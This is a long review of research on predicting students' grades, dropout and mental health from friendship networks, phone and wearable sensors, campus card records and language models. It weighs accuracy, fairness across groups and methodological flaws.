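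This is the best evidence so far that social and behavioural data can improve on predictions from past grades, but the outcome predicted is dropping out. Students with good marks can leave because of money, illness or loneliness, so past grades have less of an advantage over other data. App use may also fall because a student has already decided to leave. The features combined friendships and messages with clicks and event visits, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from social ties. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the app.

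In *When Administrative Networks Fail*, Paz (2025) built a network of 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina, linking those who took the same courses and exams. Such a network is easier to build than one from phone data, but adding students' positions in it to a dropout model did not improve the predictions, with the AUC going from 0.978 to 0.977.

The starting score left hardly any room for improvement and may have been too high. Paz had already removed two variables that revealed the outcome, one of which recorded whether a student had graduated. The most important remaining feature, the date of the student's last activity, may also reveal it if it includes activity after the three semesters used for prediction. Also, two students who take the same compulsory course may never have spoken.

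### Study partners in a physics course

Squires, Young and Weliweriya (2026) asked students in an introductory physics course directly about the people they studied with. They describe their small study, *Predicting STEM Classroom Attrition Via Data Mining of Social Dynamics*, as work in progress. They collected data on 238 students and tried to predict who would finish with a C+ or lower, about 15% of the group. Their baseline used marks from the first exam, homework and work in class during the first third of the course. It had an AUC of 0.808, a recall of 59% and a precision of 34%, so about two in three students it flagged were false alarms.

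The researchers then added one variable at a time. Knowing whether a student studied with others in an academic building, such as a library, raised the AUC by 0.023, a statistically significant gain. Knowing whether the student had at least one study partner raised it by 0.017, and knowing the hours of study with others raised it by 0.013, but neither gain was significant.

The gain from study location would be useful if it were real. Recall rose by ten percentage points, which means finding three or four more struggling students in a group with about 36 of them. But the researchers tested a dozen variables. Even if none of them mattered, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests were independent.

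The variable is also hard to interpret. It puts students who study alone in the same category as those who meet friends in a dormitory, so it may reflect a habit of going to the library more than any benefit from company. Students answered the survey after the first exam, when a bad mark could already have changed how they studied. The data also leave out everyone who withdrew from the course, a group that probably included many of the students most in need of help.

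All the social information came from a short questionnaire. If knowing where students study improves predictions, a lecturer could ask them instead of tracking their phones.

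## Copenhagen: why struggling women were detected less accurately than men

The Copenhagen models' accuracy scores are averages over a group that was 78% male, so they mostly describe how well the models worked for men. Sapiezynski and other researchers compared the results for men and women in a 2017 workshop paper, *Academic performance prediction in a gender-imbalanced environment*. The best models that ignored gender detected struggling men more accurately than struggling women.

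The researchers also found that social indicators, such as the mean GPA of a student's peers or the share of peers who were low performers, predicted low performance more accurately for men, while individual behaviour predicted it more accurately for women. They attribute the models' better results for men to the small share of women in the data.

### How one model comes to suit the majority

Suppose 78 men and 22 women at a university are struggling, and the university has to choose between two models, one based on social indicators and the other on individual behaviour. Both flag the same number of students, so neither can look better just by flagging more.

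| Invented model | Recall, 78 men | Recall, 22 women | Overall recall | Average of men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social indicators | 70% | 50% | 65.6% | 60% |
| Individual behaviour | 60% | 70% | 62.2% | 65% |

The social model finds about 55 of the men and 11 of the women, which gives the overall figure of 65.6%. Someone who saw only that figure would not know that the model misses half of the struggling women.

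A researcher who chooses features by their overall score will choose the social ones, even though they are 20 points worse for women and only 10 points better for men, because there are more than three times as many men. The individual features would score higher overall only if women made up more than a third of the struggling students. Women were 32% of the university's new students in 2013, so in this example even a representative sample could lead to the same choice.

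Kassarnig and colleagues' model used both kinds of information, but that doesn't remove the problem. Their method, linear discriminant analysis, applies the same weights to every student, and those weights depend mostly on the men's data. Gender was one of the features, but it only adds a fixed amount to a woman's score for each tier and can't make peers' grades count less for women than for men.

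It isn't clear why peers' grades predicted women's performance less well, but women may have had less choice of friends. Psylla and colleagues found that the women in the study had far more female contacts, both on Facebook and within Bluetooth range, than they would have had if gender made no difference. With about four men for every woman, a woman who preferred female friends had few to choose from, and perhaps even fewer with grades like hers.

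Questionnaire scores could also cause errors in a model that ignores gender. Women scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, so a struggling woman whose score was low for a woman might look like an average man. But women also scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on self-esteem, which would make such a model more likely to flag them as struggling, so the two effects might cancel out.

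### Too few women for a precise answer

The size of any gender gap in these data is very uncertain. If women made up 22% of Kassarnig and colleagues' low tier, the tier contained about 39 women and 140 men. If recall was 50% for women and 70% for men, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 37 percentage points.

Some common measures of unfairness make the problem worse. One is ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot a model's recall against its rate of false flags at every possible cut-off. Borchers and Baker (2024) found in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* that its values are highly skewed, to a degree that depends on the sample size. The area can't be negative, so random differences between samples push it above zero even when the model works equally well for both groups. A university that finds such a gap with only a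 few dozen women in its data should first check how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Leaving gender out of the data

The best models in the 2017 study did not use gender as an input but were still less accurate for women, so removing gender from the data does not ensure that a model treats everyone alike. Other data can also reveal a student's gender. Psylla and colleagues predicted it from the Copenhagen students' questionnaires, movements and contacts with an AUC of 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5.

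That result slightly overstates what a university could infer after deleting gender from all its records. The strongest clue was the share of a student's contacts who had the same gender, which the researchers could calculate only because they knew everyone's gender.

Leaving gender out of a model's features can still be reasonable. *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* recommends leaving demographic features out of models that identify students at risk, because they don't improve the predictions when data on students' studies are available. A university could follow this advice and still keep a separate record of gender, which it would need to check whether the model was missing more struggling women than men.

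Collecting more data about everyone may not help either. *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models* predicted first-semester GPA from demographic and school records at a private university in Japan. Its model was less accurate for the group at higher risk. Adding 33 measures of non-academic skills, collected in the first three weeks, improved the predictions slightly but didn't make them fairer.

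### Making women count for more in training

Sapiezynski and colleagues reviewed existing remedies and proposed their own, which outperformed the alternatives on the Copenhagen data. One general approach is to change the training data, either by giving more weight to errors about women (reweighting) or by copying women's records until there are as many as men's (oversampling).

In the invented example, each struggling woman would count about three and a half times. The individual features would then score higher, 65% against 60%. The university would find about four more struggling women but about eight fewer struggling men, so fewer struggling students in total. Accuracy scores can't determine whether that is an improvement, because that is a question of values.

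This remedy requires knowing students' gender to train the model but not to make predictions. However, copying adds no new information about women, and a flexible model may memorize the few in its training data.

Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, tested oversampling on 191 students taking linear algebra at a European university, 35% of them women. Their model used clicks on the course website to predict who would fail the exam. It missed 56% of the struggling women and 43% of the struggling men. It was also worse for students who had finished school in one group of countries than for those from another. Cock and colleagues then tried several ways of balancing the training data:

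| Students balanced by | Gender gap in missed students | Country gap in missed students |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 points | 16 points |
| Gender | 7 points | 26 points |
| Gender and country together | 2 points | 2 points |
| Study behaviour | 1 point | 9 points |

Balancing by gender alone nearly halved the gender gap but made the country gap much worse, which a university that checked only gender would have missed.

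Balancing by study behaviour doesn't require a record of gender or country. The researchers sorted students into five groups by habits such as how regularly they worked and whether they kept up with the course, then copied the records of students in the smaller groups. This reduced both gaps in missed students but increased the difference between men and women in false flags. The model therefore came closer to equal opportunity but didn't achieve equalised odds, which also covers false flags.

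These figures come from very few students. If men and women failed at the same rate, there were about 28 struggling women, or three in each of the ten test groups, so a gap of 13 points could easily be due to chance. Cock and colleagues also tried up to five versions of each remedy and reported the one with the smallest gaps, so the remedies would probably work less well on new students.

The same researchers found a gap in data from an educational game for middle-school pupils, where the numbers of boys and girls were almost equal. Their model missed 70% of the boys who needed help and 53% of the girls. Having fewer students of one sex in the data is therefore not the only possible cause of such a gap.

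A more recent study of school students also offers little evidence that copying records makes predictions fairer. *Balancing Act* (Cheng, Pei and Liu, 2025) studied 215 students taking an advanced statistics course at seven high schools in Indiana. Men and women were equally represented, but 88% of the students were White or Asian, so the researchers balanced the data by race. Accuracy rose sharply, but the gap between racial groups in the share of students flagged became significantly larger. The other three fairness measures did not change significantly.

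Even the gain in accuracy is doubtful, because Cheng and colleagues seem to have copied records before dividing them into training and test sets. To balance the groups, they would have needed seven or eight entries for each of the 25 or so students in the smaller group. Some of those students would then have appeared in both sets, which would have inflated the scores.

The evidence on fairness is thin because the test set, before any copying, contained about 54 students, only six of them from the smaller group. Flagging one more of those six students would change the group's rate by 17 percentage points, and the researchers treated any gap below 20 points as acceptable.

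### A lower threshold for women

Many models give each student a risk score, and the university flags everyone above a threshold. The university can find more struggling women by lowering the threshold for women only, without retraining the model or changing any man's result.

Suppose the invented example includes 110 women, 22 struggling and 88 doing fine. At the shared threshold, the social model flags 11 of the struggling women and about 9 of those doing fine. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, raising recall for women to 70% would also raise the number of women flagged unnecessarily to about 20. The university would find about four more women who need help and make about 11 more unnecessary offers of help.

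The lower threshold gives men and women equal recall, but false flags become more common among women because the model still has less useful information about them. To make both kinds of error equal for men and women, the university would have to find better information about women or make its predictions for men worse.

The university would also have to use each student's gender when it decides whom to flag, so a man and a woman with the same risk score could get different results. Dunkelau and Duong write that equalised odds usually requires separate thresholds and that these may not be legal everywhere.

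### Separate models for men and women

If different information helps predict men's and women's grades, a university could fit a separate model for each group. The largest test of this idea, *Interactions of Gender with Predictors of Academic Achievement* (Hauspie, Schelfhout and colleagues, 2023), used no phone data. It covered 5,016 first-year students on 16 programmes at Ghent University between 2016 and 2018, and used school results, academic tests, questionnaires about motivation and study habits, and family background to predict their grades that year.

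The researchers first fitted one model to all the students on each programme. The average size of its errors differed significantly between men and women on three of the 16 programmes. An effect size here is the difference in average error, measured in standard deviations:

| Programme | Larger gender | Larger errors for | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 86% women | Men | 0.46 |
| Rehabilitation science and physiotherapy | 64% women | Men | 0.28 |
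| Engineering | 80% men | Women | 0.57 |
| Engineering technology | 90% men | No significant difference | 0.12 |

Engineering is the programme most like the Copenhagen sample, and its model did worse for women. Engineering technology had an even larger majority of men but showed no clear gap, perhaps because it had only 44 women. Across the 16 programmes, gaps tended to be larger where the numbers of men and women were more unequal, but the correlation (0.49) was just short of statistical significance.

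The small differences at Ghent don't contradict the Copenhagen result. Hauspie and colleagues measured the average error for all students, whereas the Copenhagen researchers measured how well their models detected low performers. A model could have the same average error for men and women and still miss more of the struggling women, for example by overestimating the weakest women and underestimating the strongest. The Ghent models also didn't use information about friends, which worked better for men than for women in Copenhagen.

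Hauspie and colleagues then fitted separate models for men and women on each programme, and these generally had smaller errors than the shared models. The improvement was significant for men on seven programmes and for women on three, though the women's model in applied linguistics was significantly worse. In engineering, errors fell for both genders, and the gap between men's and women's errors shrank from 0.57 to 0.27 standard deviations. But the number of programmes with a significant gap rose from three to five, so separate models can improve predictions for both genders without making them equally accurate.

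The gains may be partly an illusion. Hauspie and colleagues penalized models for using extra predictors, but they don't describe testing them on students whose data they hadn't used to build them. A model fitted only to the 57 men in linguistics will usually match those men better than a model fitted to everyone, even if it works no better for next year's men. The pattern of gains fits this explanation:

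| Group | Students | Extra variation in grades explained by separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Men in veterinary medicine | 49 | 27 points |
| Men in linguistics | 57 | 26 points |
| Women in engineering technology | 44 | 22 points |
| Men in engineering | 269 | 3 points |
| Women in psychology | 600 | 1 point |

The largest gains were mostly in small groups, where a model can most easily fit accidental patterns. But the gains may be real, because a model shared by both genders mostly reflects the larger one and has the most room to improve on the smaller one. Predicting the grades of the next year's students would show which explanation is right.

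The men's and women's models for the same programme shared only 22% of their predictors on average. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because two small samples can easily lead to different choices among overlapping predictors, such as self-control and conscientiousness.

Separate models would be harder to fit in Copenhagen, where the model for women would have to learn from about 39 low performers. Students who are neither men nor women have even less chance of a useful model. *Decision Tree-Based Predictive Models for Academic Achievement Using College Students' Support Networks* (2021) fitted separate models for men and women but none for other students, because there were too few. Its data included more women than men, which it says probably helped the women's models. The Copenhagen questionnaire offered only two gender options, so nobody could check how well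 a model worked for other students.

### An offer of help or a penalty

Who is harmed by a difference in recall depends on how the university uses the flags. If it offers tutoring to everyone the model flags, the gap harms women, because in the invented example half of the struggling women get no offer, compared with 30% of the struggling men. Those women may also need help more than most, since the University Post, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, reports that the Danish think tank DEA found a higher risk of dropping out among students in the gender minority on their degree.

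False flags do much less harm here, since a student who is doing fine can ignore an email about tutoring. But if tutoring places are limited, a student flagged by mistake may take a place from someone who needs it. Cheng and colleagues also warn that repeatedly giving one group unnecessary material could reinforce existing disparities.

If the university instead used the same flags to withdraw scholarships, the gap would harm men, because the model would still flag 70% of the struggling men but only 50% of the struggling women. The worst errors would be false flags, which would take money from students who were doing well. Lowering the threshold for women was a reasonable way to offer more of them help, but here it would increase the number of women who wrongly lost a scholarship from about 9 to about 20.

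Some uses fall between help and a penalty. At Ghent, the system that supplied Hauspie and colleagues' data advises students with a very low chance of success to improve their basic skills or consider another programme. That could save a student a wasted year. But if the model wrongly gives a woman in engineering a low chance, the advice could lead her to leave a programme she would have passed. The error is less harmful than refusing her a place, because she can ignore the advice, but she may follow it if she already doubts her ability.

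Predictions harm students most when they replace the students' own results. Cock and colleagues cite the algorithm that predicted British pupils' exam grades during the pandemic. It gave about 40% of pupils lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and most of those pupils were disadvantaged.

The case for equalised odds also depends on what happens to flagged students. Dunkelau and Duong argue that if a minority group contains more struggling students, a model with equal error rates will direct more help to that group and gradually narrow the gap in results. If flagged students are penalised instead, the same model will direct more penalties to that group and could widen the gap.

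## Predicting in the first week of term, and testing on the next year's students

A university has to flag students before their grades exist, whether it then offers them tutoring or withdraws their scholarships. Most of the phone data in the Danish models came from the same months as the grades. Zhang and colleagues (2025) used only data recorded by the end of the first week of term, and tested their models on the next year's students as well as on students from the same year.

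### One week of data and three models

The data cover 188 students in spring 2018 and 196 in spring 2019, and include call logs, Bluetooth, location, sleep and survey answers. They come from a study of University of Washington undergraduates that later researchers call GLOBEM. According to *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the study ran from 2018 to 2021 and recorded 497 people with phones and Fitbit wristbands. About 59% of these participants were women, whereas most of those in the Copenhagen data were men.

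Zhang and colleagues split students into two tiers at a term GPA of 3.2. That is a little above a B average at most American universities, so a "low performer" here may be passing everything comfortably. With a single cut-off, a student who slips from 3.25 to 3.15 changes tier, while one who falls from 3.1 to 1.9 does not.

They compared three models:

- Logistic regression is the method from the 2021 Danish study. With only two tiers, it flags a student when the weighted sum of the features falls on the wrong side of a fixed line.
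- A convolutional neural network slides small sets of weights along a list of numbers to pick out local patterns, then combines these patterns in further layers. Unlike logistic regression, it can learn by itself that two behaviours matter only in combination.
- A multi-task neural network learns more than one task at once, and the tasks share some of its layers. A pattern that helps with only one task by accident has less influence on the shared layers. This model also learned from students' earlier GPAs.

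The third model therefore had information that a university already holds, and its score can't be credited to the phones alone.

### Scores within a single year

With two tiers of students, a model that gives everyone the same label has a balanced accuracy of 50%, compared with 33% in the three-tier Danish studies. Zhang and colleagues also report a much better baseline, the student's GPA from the term before:

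| Trained and tested on the same year | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous term's GPA alone | 80.7% | 67.2% |
| Logistic regression | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network | 91.8% | 86.6% |

In 2018, logistic regression beat the baseline of looking up last term's grades by only 0.7 points, or about one student. In 2019 it was almost 19 points better, mostly because the baseline lost 13.5 points, while logistic regression gained 4.4. How much a simple model of phone and survey data appears to add to past grades therefore depends heavily on which year is tested.

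The convolutional network beat the baseline in both years, by 11 and 19 points. These are the most impressive scores for week-one phone data in the studies covered so far, but there are two reasons to distrust them. A neural network has many adjustable weights and can easily fit accidental patterns in data from fewer than 200 students. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge in an appendix that some information from the test data reached the models before the test. This problem, called leakage, usually inflates scores.

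Training and testing a model on the same year also creates a practical problem. The researchers needed grades from the end of the 2019 term to fit the 2019 model, so an adviser in the first week of that term could only have used a model trained on earlier students.

### Training on 2018 and testing on 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran that test too, and two of the three models failed it:

| Trained on 2018, tested on 2019 | Balanced accuracy |
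|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.0% |
| Convolutional network | 55.9% |
| Previous term's GPA alone | 67.2% |
| Multi-task network | 71.2% |

Logistic regression scored 50% because it classified every student as a high performer, so it would have given an adviser no names. The convolutional network, which had scored 91.8% on the 2018 students, scored barely higher than 50%. If a quarter of the 2019 students were low performers, its score would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the result could easily be due to chance.

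The model may have gone from 81.4% to labelling everyone the same because its weights reflected accidents of the 2018 data, or because the measurements themselves shifted. Suppose a model flags anyone who sleeps less than 6.5 hours a night, and the next year's wristbands record 45 minutes more sleep for everybody. A student who would have registered 6 hours now registers 6.75 and is not flagged, even though the students' ranking by sleep is unchanged. The Washington study used two kinds of Fitbit over its four years, so such shifts are a realistic worry, though they may not be what went wrong between 2018 and 2019. With only one week of data, a storm or a public holiday could also change everyone's recorded behaviour at once.

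If a shift like that was the cause, a fairly simple remedy is available. The university could rank the new students by their scores and contact the bottom fifth, instead of using last year's cut-off. This needs no new grades. But a result of 50% at one cut-off doesn't show whether the ranking was useful.

The multi-task network did beat past grades, by four points. An invented class of 100 shows what this would mean to an adviser. Let 30 students be low performers, and let each method be equally accurate for both tiers:

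| | Struggling students found | Students flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Previous term's GPA alone | 20 | 23 |
| Multi-task network | 21 | 20 |

The university would have to collect a week of data on the whole class's calls, locations and sleep to identify one more struggling student and raise three fewer false alarms. Even that gain is uncertain, because the two methods' scores differ by only four points and, with 196 test students, each score has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points. Both methods were tested on the same students, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than those margins suggest, but the difference is still small.

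The network had also trained on earlier data from some of the test students, because about 21% of the students, or some 40 people, returned for the second year. If it classified 85% of the returning students correctly, an overall score of 71.2% would imply only about 68% for the rest, almost the same as using past grades alone. The 85% is a guess, so the real effect could be smaller or larger. A cleaner test would leave out the returning students.

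Comparing two versions of the multi-task network, both trained with earlier GPAs but only one with the phone data, would isolate the phone data's contribution. The Danish researchers made a comparison of this kind and found no measurable gain from adding phone data to school records. The Washington transfer results are consistent with that finding.

Both terms in the study were spring terms, when even first-year students usually have some university grades. In the test at Virginia's community colleges, behavioural data improved predictions most for new students, because the colleges had no earlier grades for them. A week-one model might therefore be more useful in a student's first term, which neither of these spring tests covers.

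Models trained on this kind of data often transfer poorly. *TimeSRL* (2026), which covers phone and wearable data on mental health, describes a recurring finding that models which fit one group well can do much worse on another.

### Students who change tier

Past grades can't identify a strong student who is about to do badly. If phone data could identify that student in the first week, the data would be valuable even if the overall prediction score were modest.

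The GPA baseline seems to put every student in last term's tier, since it had the same score on the 2019 students in both set-ups. If so, it is wrong only about students who changed tier, and its scores show how much movement there was. On that assumption, an average of 19% of the students in each tier in 2018 had been in the other tier the term before, compared with 33% in 2019. That would explain why past grades did so much worse in the second year.

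In the invented class, the rule misses ten struggling students, all of whom did well last term. It also wrongly flags 23 students, all of whom did badly last term but have since improved. A better predictor has to classify at least some of these 33 students correctly.

Zhang and colleagues checked their models separately on students who stayed in a tier, rose or fell. Logistic regression correctly identified more than 75% of those who fell. That figure fits only the model trained and tested within 2019. The model trained on 2018 data classified every student as a high performer, so it must have missed every student who fell, and it was right about those who rose only because it gave everyone the same label.

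The same chart shows results for the two neural networks, which are consistent with the harder test of training on 2018 data and testing on 2019 data. Comparing the three models directly from the chart is misleading, because logistic regression was good at spotting decline only when it had grades from the same term. A university that had to act in week one would not have had those grades, and logistic regression would have been the worst of the three.

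Even the 75% needs careful interpretation, because a small drop from above 3.2 to below it counts the same as a drop of a whole point.

### Which features mattered

Zhang and colleagues give two lists of the top 30 features, and neither includes any from the call logs. Calls and texts did give some of the best predictions in the Copenhagen study, but mainly because the researchers could use them to identify each student's contacts and look up those contacts' grades.

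Calls may also have been a poor record of friendship by 2018, since students could talk and write to each other through apps that leave nothing in a phone's call log. Calls could still be informative despite ranking outside the top 30, because they may overlap with features that did make the lists. Still, these lists don't support collecting call logs for early warning.

### The best model on new students was the least fair

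The researchers also compared the models' fairness across race, gender, sexual orientation and whether students were first-generation (their parents did not finish college). The multi-task network, the only model that predicted new students' grades better than past grades did, was the least fair of the three.

This leaves a university with an awkward choice, but the ranking partly reflects how fairness measures work. The transferred logistic regression flagged no students, so it satisfies equalised odds perfectly but is useless, like the AdaFair model on the law school data.

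The unfairness of the multi-task network could still be real. The network learned from earlier GPAs, and if first-generation students had a hard first term because they were new to university life, a model that relies on that term may underestimate their later grades. Alternatively, the network may have learned most about the largest groups. Giving smaller groups more weight in training would help mainly with this second cause.

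With fewer than 200 students a year, such gaps are as hard to measure precisely as they were in Copenhagen, and checking four characteristics made it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance. The finding is a good reason to check fairness again each year, but weaker evidence that multi-task networks are less fair in general.

### Language models that read phone summaries

Every model described so far was trained on data from students whose outcomes the researchers already knew, which makes new cohorts hard to predict. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might avoid this problem because they need no labelled examples from the university. A researcher can turn a student's sensor data into text, such as a list of hours slept on each of the last 14 days, and ask the model for a judgment. The model can draw on general knowledge about sleep and stress from its original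 training.

Early attempts went badly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash two weeks of data on each of 88 students in Melbourne. They gave it data from one type of sensor at a time and asked it to fill in a loneliness questionnaire, scored from 8 to 32, as the student would. Its scores were off by an average of 7.4 points with screen or battery data, 9.7 with call data and 11.1 with keyboard data. A random forest trained on the students' data had an average error of 4.0, although it could use all the sensors together and the researchers chose its features using the same cross-validation that they used to measure its error.

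With keyboard data, the language model overestimated students' self-reported loneliness by 10.9 points on average, which accounts for almost all of its 11.1-point error.

Wu and colleagues then gave the model one worked example for each student, using that student's own mid-semester data and answers. The errors fell to between 5.2 and 7.2 points, and calls became the least useful source. Part of the improvement may not come from the phone data, because the model could do fairly well by repeating the student's earlier answers.

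Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language*, found a similar problem in data on 215 Dartmouth students from 2017 to 2022. The models used a week of phone data to forecast whether a student's anxiety and depression would be normal, mild, moderate or severe a week later. When given no examples, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 classified everyone as normal, a third classified nearly everyone as moderate, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified nearly everyone as mild.

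With well-chosen examples, the language models reached an average F1 score of about 0.44 across the four levels. Logistic regression reached 0.50, and the best trained neural network reached 0.58. Feng and colleagues trained on the earlier weeks of each student's data and tested on the later weeks of the same student. Including each student's identity as an input raised the neural networks' scores by more than 0.3. New students have no earlier data to train on, so the 0.58 doesn't show how well the network would predict for next year's intake.

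The most recent result is much better for language models. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits the job among six copies of GPT-5.4. Four of them each compare data on one behaviour (sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use) from two fortnights at least 50 days apart, using a short summary of earlier research on that behaviour. A fifth combines their reports, and the sixth works through the questionnaire and decides whether the student's symptoms improved, stayed the same or got worse.

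Ji and colleagues tested this on 124 students from the Washington study and 40 from Dartmouth, and compared it with five trained models. Always giving the same answer would score 33%:

| Balanced accuracy | Best trained model | Language models in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, Washington | 46% | 57% |
| Depression, Dartmouth | 44% | 52% |
| Anxiety, Washington | 42% | 43% |
| Anxiety, Dartmouth | 46% | 47% |

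When the researchers put the same Washington data into a single request instead of working in stages, GPT-5.4 scored 33% for depression, no better than guessing. The trained models were at a disadvantage because they learned from only 290 pairs of questionnaires in Washington and 93 at Dartmouth, and could use only daily summaries. The samples are also small, so the improvement over the best trained model in ordinary accuracy for depression comes to about 11 students in Washington and one or two at Dartmouth.

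All the methods also used the student's first questionnaire score. That score is informative by itself, because a student who reports no symptoms can't improve, and one who reports severe symptoms has more room to get better than worse. Ji and colleagues tried removing several parts of their system, but never the sensor data, so their results don't show how much the phones and wristbands add to the first questionnaire.

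Language models usefully explain their answers in words, but the explanations can be unsound. In one example published by Ji and colleagues, the system listed "less data loss" as a sign that a student had become more active, though gaps in the data may mean only that the student forgot to charge a wristband. The researchers did not test whether the explanations were accurate. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) uses StudentLife, GLOBEM and the Dartmouth data to audit whether language models go beyond the evidence when they explain sensor data. A wrong explanation could do harm in advising, since a student told that poor sleep explains a bad term may stop looking for the real reason.

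Wu, Feng, Ji and their colleagues tested language models on loneliness, depression or anxiety, but not on grades. Loneliness and depression are harder for a university to look up than grades, so it has fewer alternatives to phone data for predicting them. A language model would have to predict grades more accurately than last term's GPA does, and its prompt could include that GPA along with the phone summary. StudentLife contains grades and could be used for a first trial, but it has GPAs for only 30 undergraduates, so the result would be as imprecise as SmartGPA's.

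## Universities that track students by card, Wi-Fi and phone app

The researchers in Copenhagen and Washington had to recruit volunteers and collect data from their phones. A university often doesn't need to recruit anyone, because its card readers and Wi-Fi network already record where students are, for purposes such as taking payments and maintaining the network. It can also require students to install an attendance app. These systems can cover nearly everyone, including the weaker students who tend not to volunteer for research, but students may not know that anyone is analysing the records.

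| System | What it records | Sign of attendance | Sign of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID card | Card, place and time of each swipe | A swipe in or near the classroom | Two cards used repeatedly at the same place and time |
| Wi-Fi log | The access point a device connects to, and when | The device stays on the classroom's access point during a class | Two students' devices stay on the same access point at the same time |
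| Beacon app | The Bluetooth beacons near a phone, and when | The app detects the classroom's beacons during a class | Two phones are near the same beacon at the same time |

All three systems locate a card or device, which may not be with its owner. Card records also have long gaps, because a student who attends a lecture without using the card leaves no record of being there.

### Regular meals and showers in Chengdu

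Most Chinese universities give each student a smart card that works as identification and pays for many things on campus. *Orderness Predicts Academic Performance* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2017) used card records from 18,960 undergraduates at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China between 2009 and 2015. The records covered about 20 million meals and 3.4 million showers, as well as library visits. The teaching buildings had no card readers at their doors, so the team used how often students fetched drinking water there as a rough measure of class attendance.

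The team wanted to know whether students with regular habits got better grades. They put each student's showers in order, replaced each time with one of 48 half-hour slots, and calculated

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i\right)^{-1}\ln n$$

In this formula, n is the number of showers, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of slots, starting at shower i, that has not occurred earlier in the sequence. If no such run exists, Λᵢ is 0. A student with regular habits repeats long runs, which makes the Λ values large and S small. Over 40 showers, a student who always showers in the same half-hour has an S of 0.70, while one who never uses the same half-hour twice has an S of 3.69. The team used the same formula for meals. Because the order of the slots matters, a student who eats breakfast, lunch and supper in turn counts as more regular than one who has the same mix of mealtimes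 in a jumbled order.

GPA had a rank correlation of 0.148 with regularity in showering, 0.178 with regularity in eating meals, 0.187 with regularity in visiting the library and 0.215 with regularity in fetching water. All four were highly significant, but with this many students even a correlation of 0.03 would be. Regular mealtimes account for about 3% of the variation in students' GPA ranks. The 2017 abstract describes GPA as "strongly correlated" with regularity, while the later abstract that Cao, Gao and colleagues (2018) posted with their *Supplementary Dataset from Orderliness predicts academic performance* describes the correlation only as significant.

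Cao and colleagues then trained a model on one semester and used it to rank students' grades in the next. With library visits and water alone, it put between 63% and 67% of pairs of students in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding regularity raised the score by 3.8 points in the second semester, but the gain shrank every semester, to 1.5 points by the fifth. The team had every student's GPA for each semester but didn't report how well the previous semester's GPA alone would have predicted the ranking.

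*Predicting Academic Performance for College Students (2019)*, another study of card data, also found that students with regular habits had better grades. The paper suggests that first-semester grades still depend heavily on what students learned in high school.

Cao and colleagues hope that administrators can "guide students to behave like excellent ones" and so make them excellent. Their data don't support this. Conscientious students may both eat at regular times and study hard, in which case getting other students to eat regularly wouldn't improve their grades. The team encrypted the student IDs but do not mention asking students for permission. Students could hardly have avoided being in the data, since many things on campus could be paid for only by card.

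### Inferring friendships from purchases in Arizona

*Using Big Data for Predicting Freshman Retention* (Ram, Wang and colleagues, 2015) used card records to predict which first-year students at the University of Arizona would drop out. The data covered about 6,500 students who started in 2012, of whom 479 left after the first semester.

Two students counted as linked if both used their cards at the same place within a minute of each other at least three times in two weeks. The repetition matters because strangers often stand in the same queue. Requiring two joint purchases instead of one removed 96% of the links. On average, only about 2,200 of the 6,500 students had any link in a given two-week period. The lack of a link is weak evidence of loneliness, because a student without one may just bring lunch from home.

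The strength of the link from one student to another was the share of the first student's joint purchases that were made with the second. For example, if student 47 makes four joint purchases, all with student 212, the link from 47 to 212 has a strength of 1. If student 212 also makes twelve joint purchases with other people, the link from 212 to 47 has a strength of 0.25. The researchers also tracked whether each student's circle was growing or shrinking, and measured routine by how well a program could predict where the student would next use the card. The program was right 41% of the time for students who stayed and 31% of the time for those who left.

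The model used the first 12 weeks of a 16-week semester. The university records included high school GPA and admission test scores, but no university grades, because the students did not have any yet:

| Data used | Recall for dropouts | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University records | 50.6% | 11.5% | 0.643 |
| Records and routine | 59.5% | 12.1% | 0.686 |
| Records and social links | 69.6% | 21.0% | 0.804 |
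| All three | 73.8% | 21.2% | 0.821 |

With the card data added to the records, the model would have found about 110 more of the 479 dropouts, with over 500 fewer false alarms. Most of this large improvement came from the social links. The improvement fits the results from Virginia's community colleges, where behavioural data also helped most with new students. But the full model would still have flagged about 1,300 students who stayed, roughly four for every dropout it found. Ram and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an email or a phone call.

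Some of the improvement may come from students who had already left. The university says many students decide to leave within the first 12 weeks, and often within the first four. Someone who goes home in week six stops buying coffee and disappears from the network, so the model may be detecting a departure that has already happened. Testing it on only the first four weeks of purchases would show how much this matters. The researchers also tested the model on students from the same year and left other years for future work.

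The researchers also predicted who would leave by the end of the first year, this time including first-semester grades. Precision rose from 21% to 40%, which they took as confirmation that grades are powerful predictors. However, the published rates imply that about 20% of students in this test were dropouts, compared with 7% in the first, and precision rises with the share of dropouts even if the model is no better. At the original 7%, the second model's precision would have been about 17%. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of dropouts, fell from 0.82 to 0.77.

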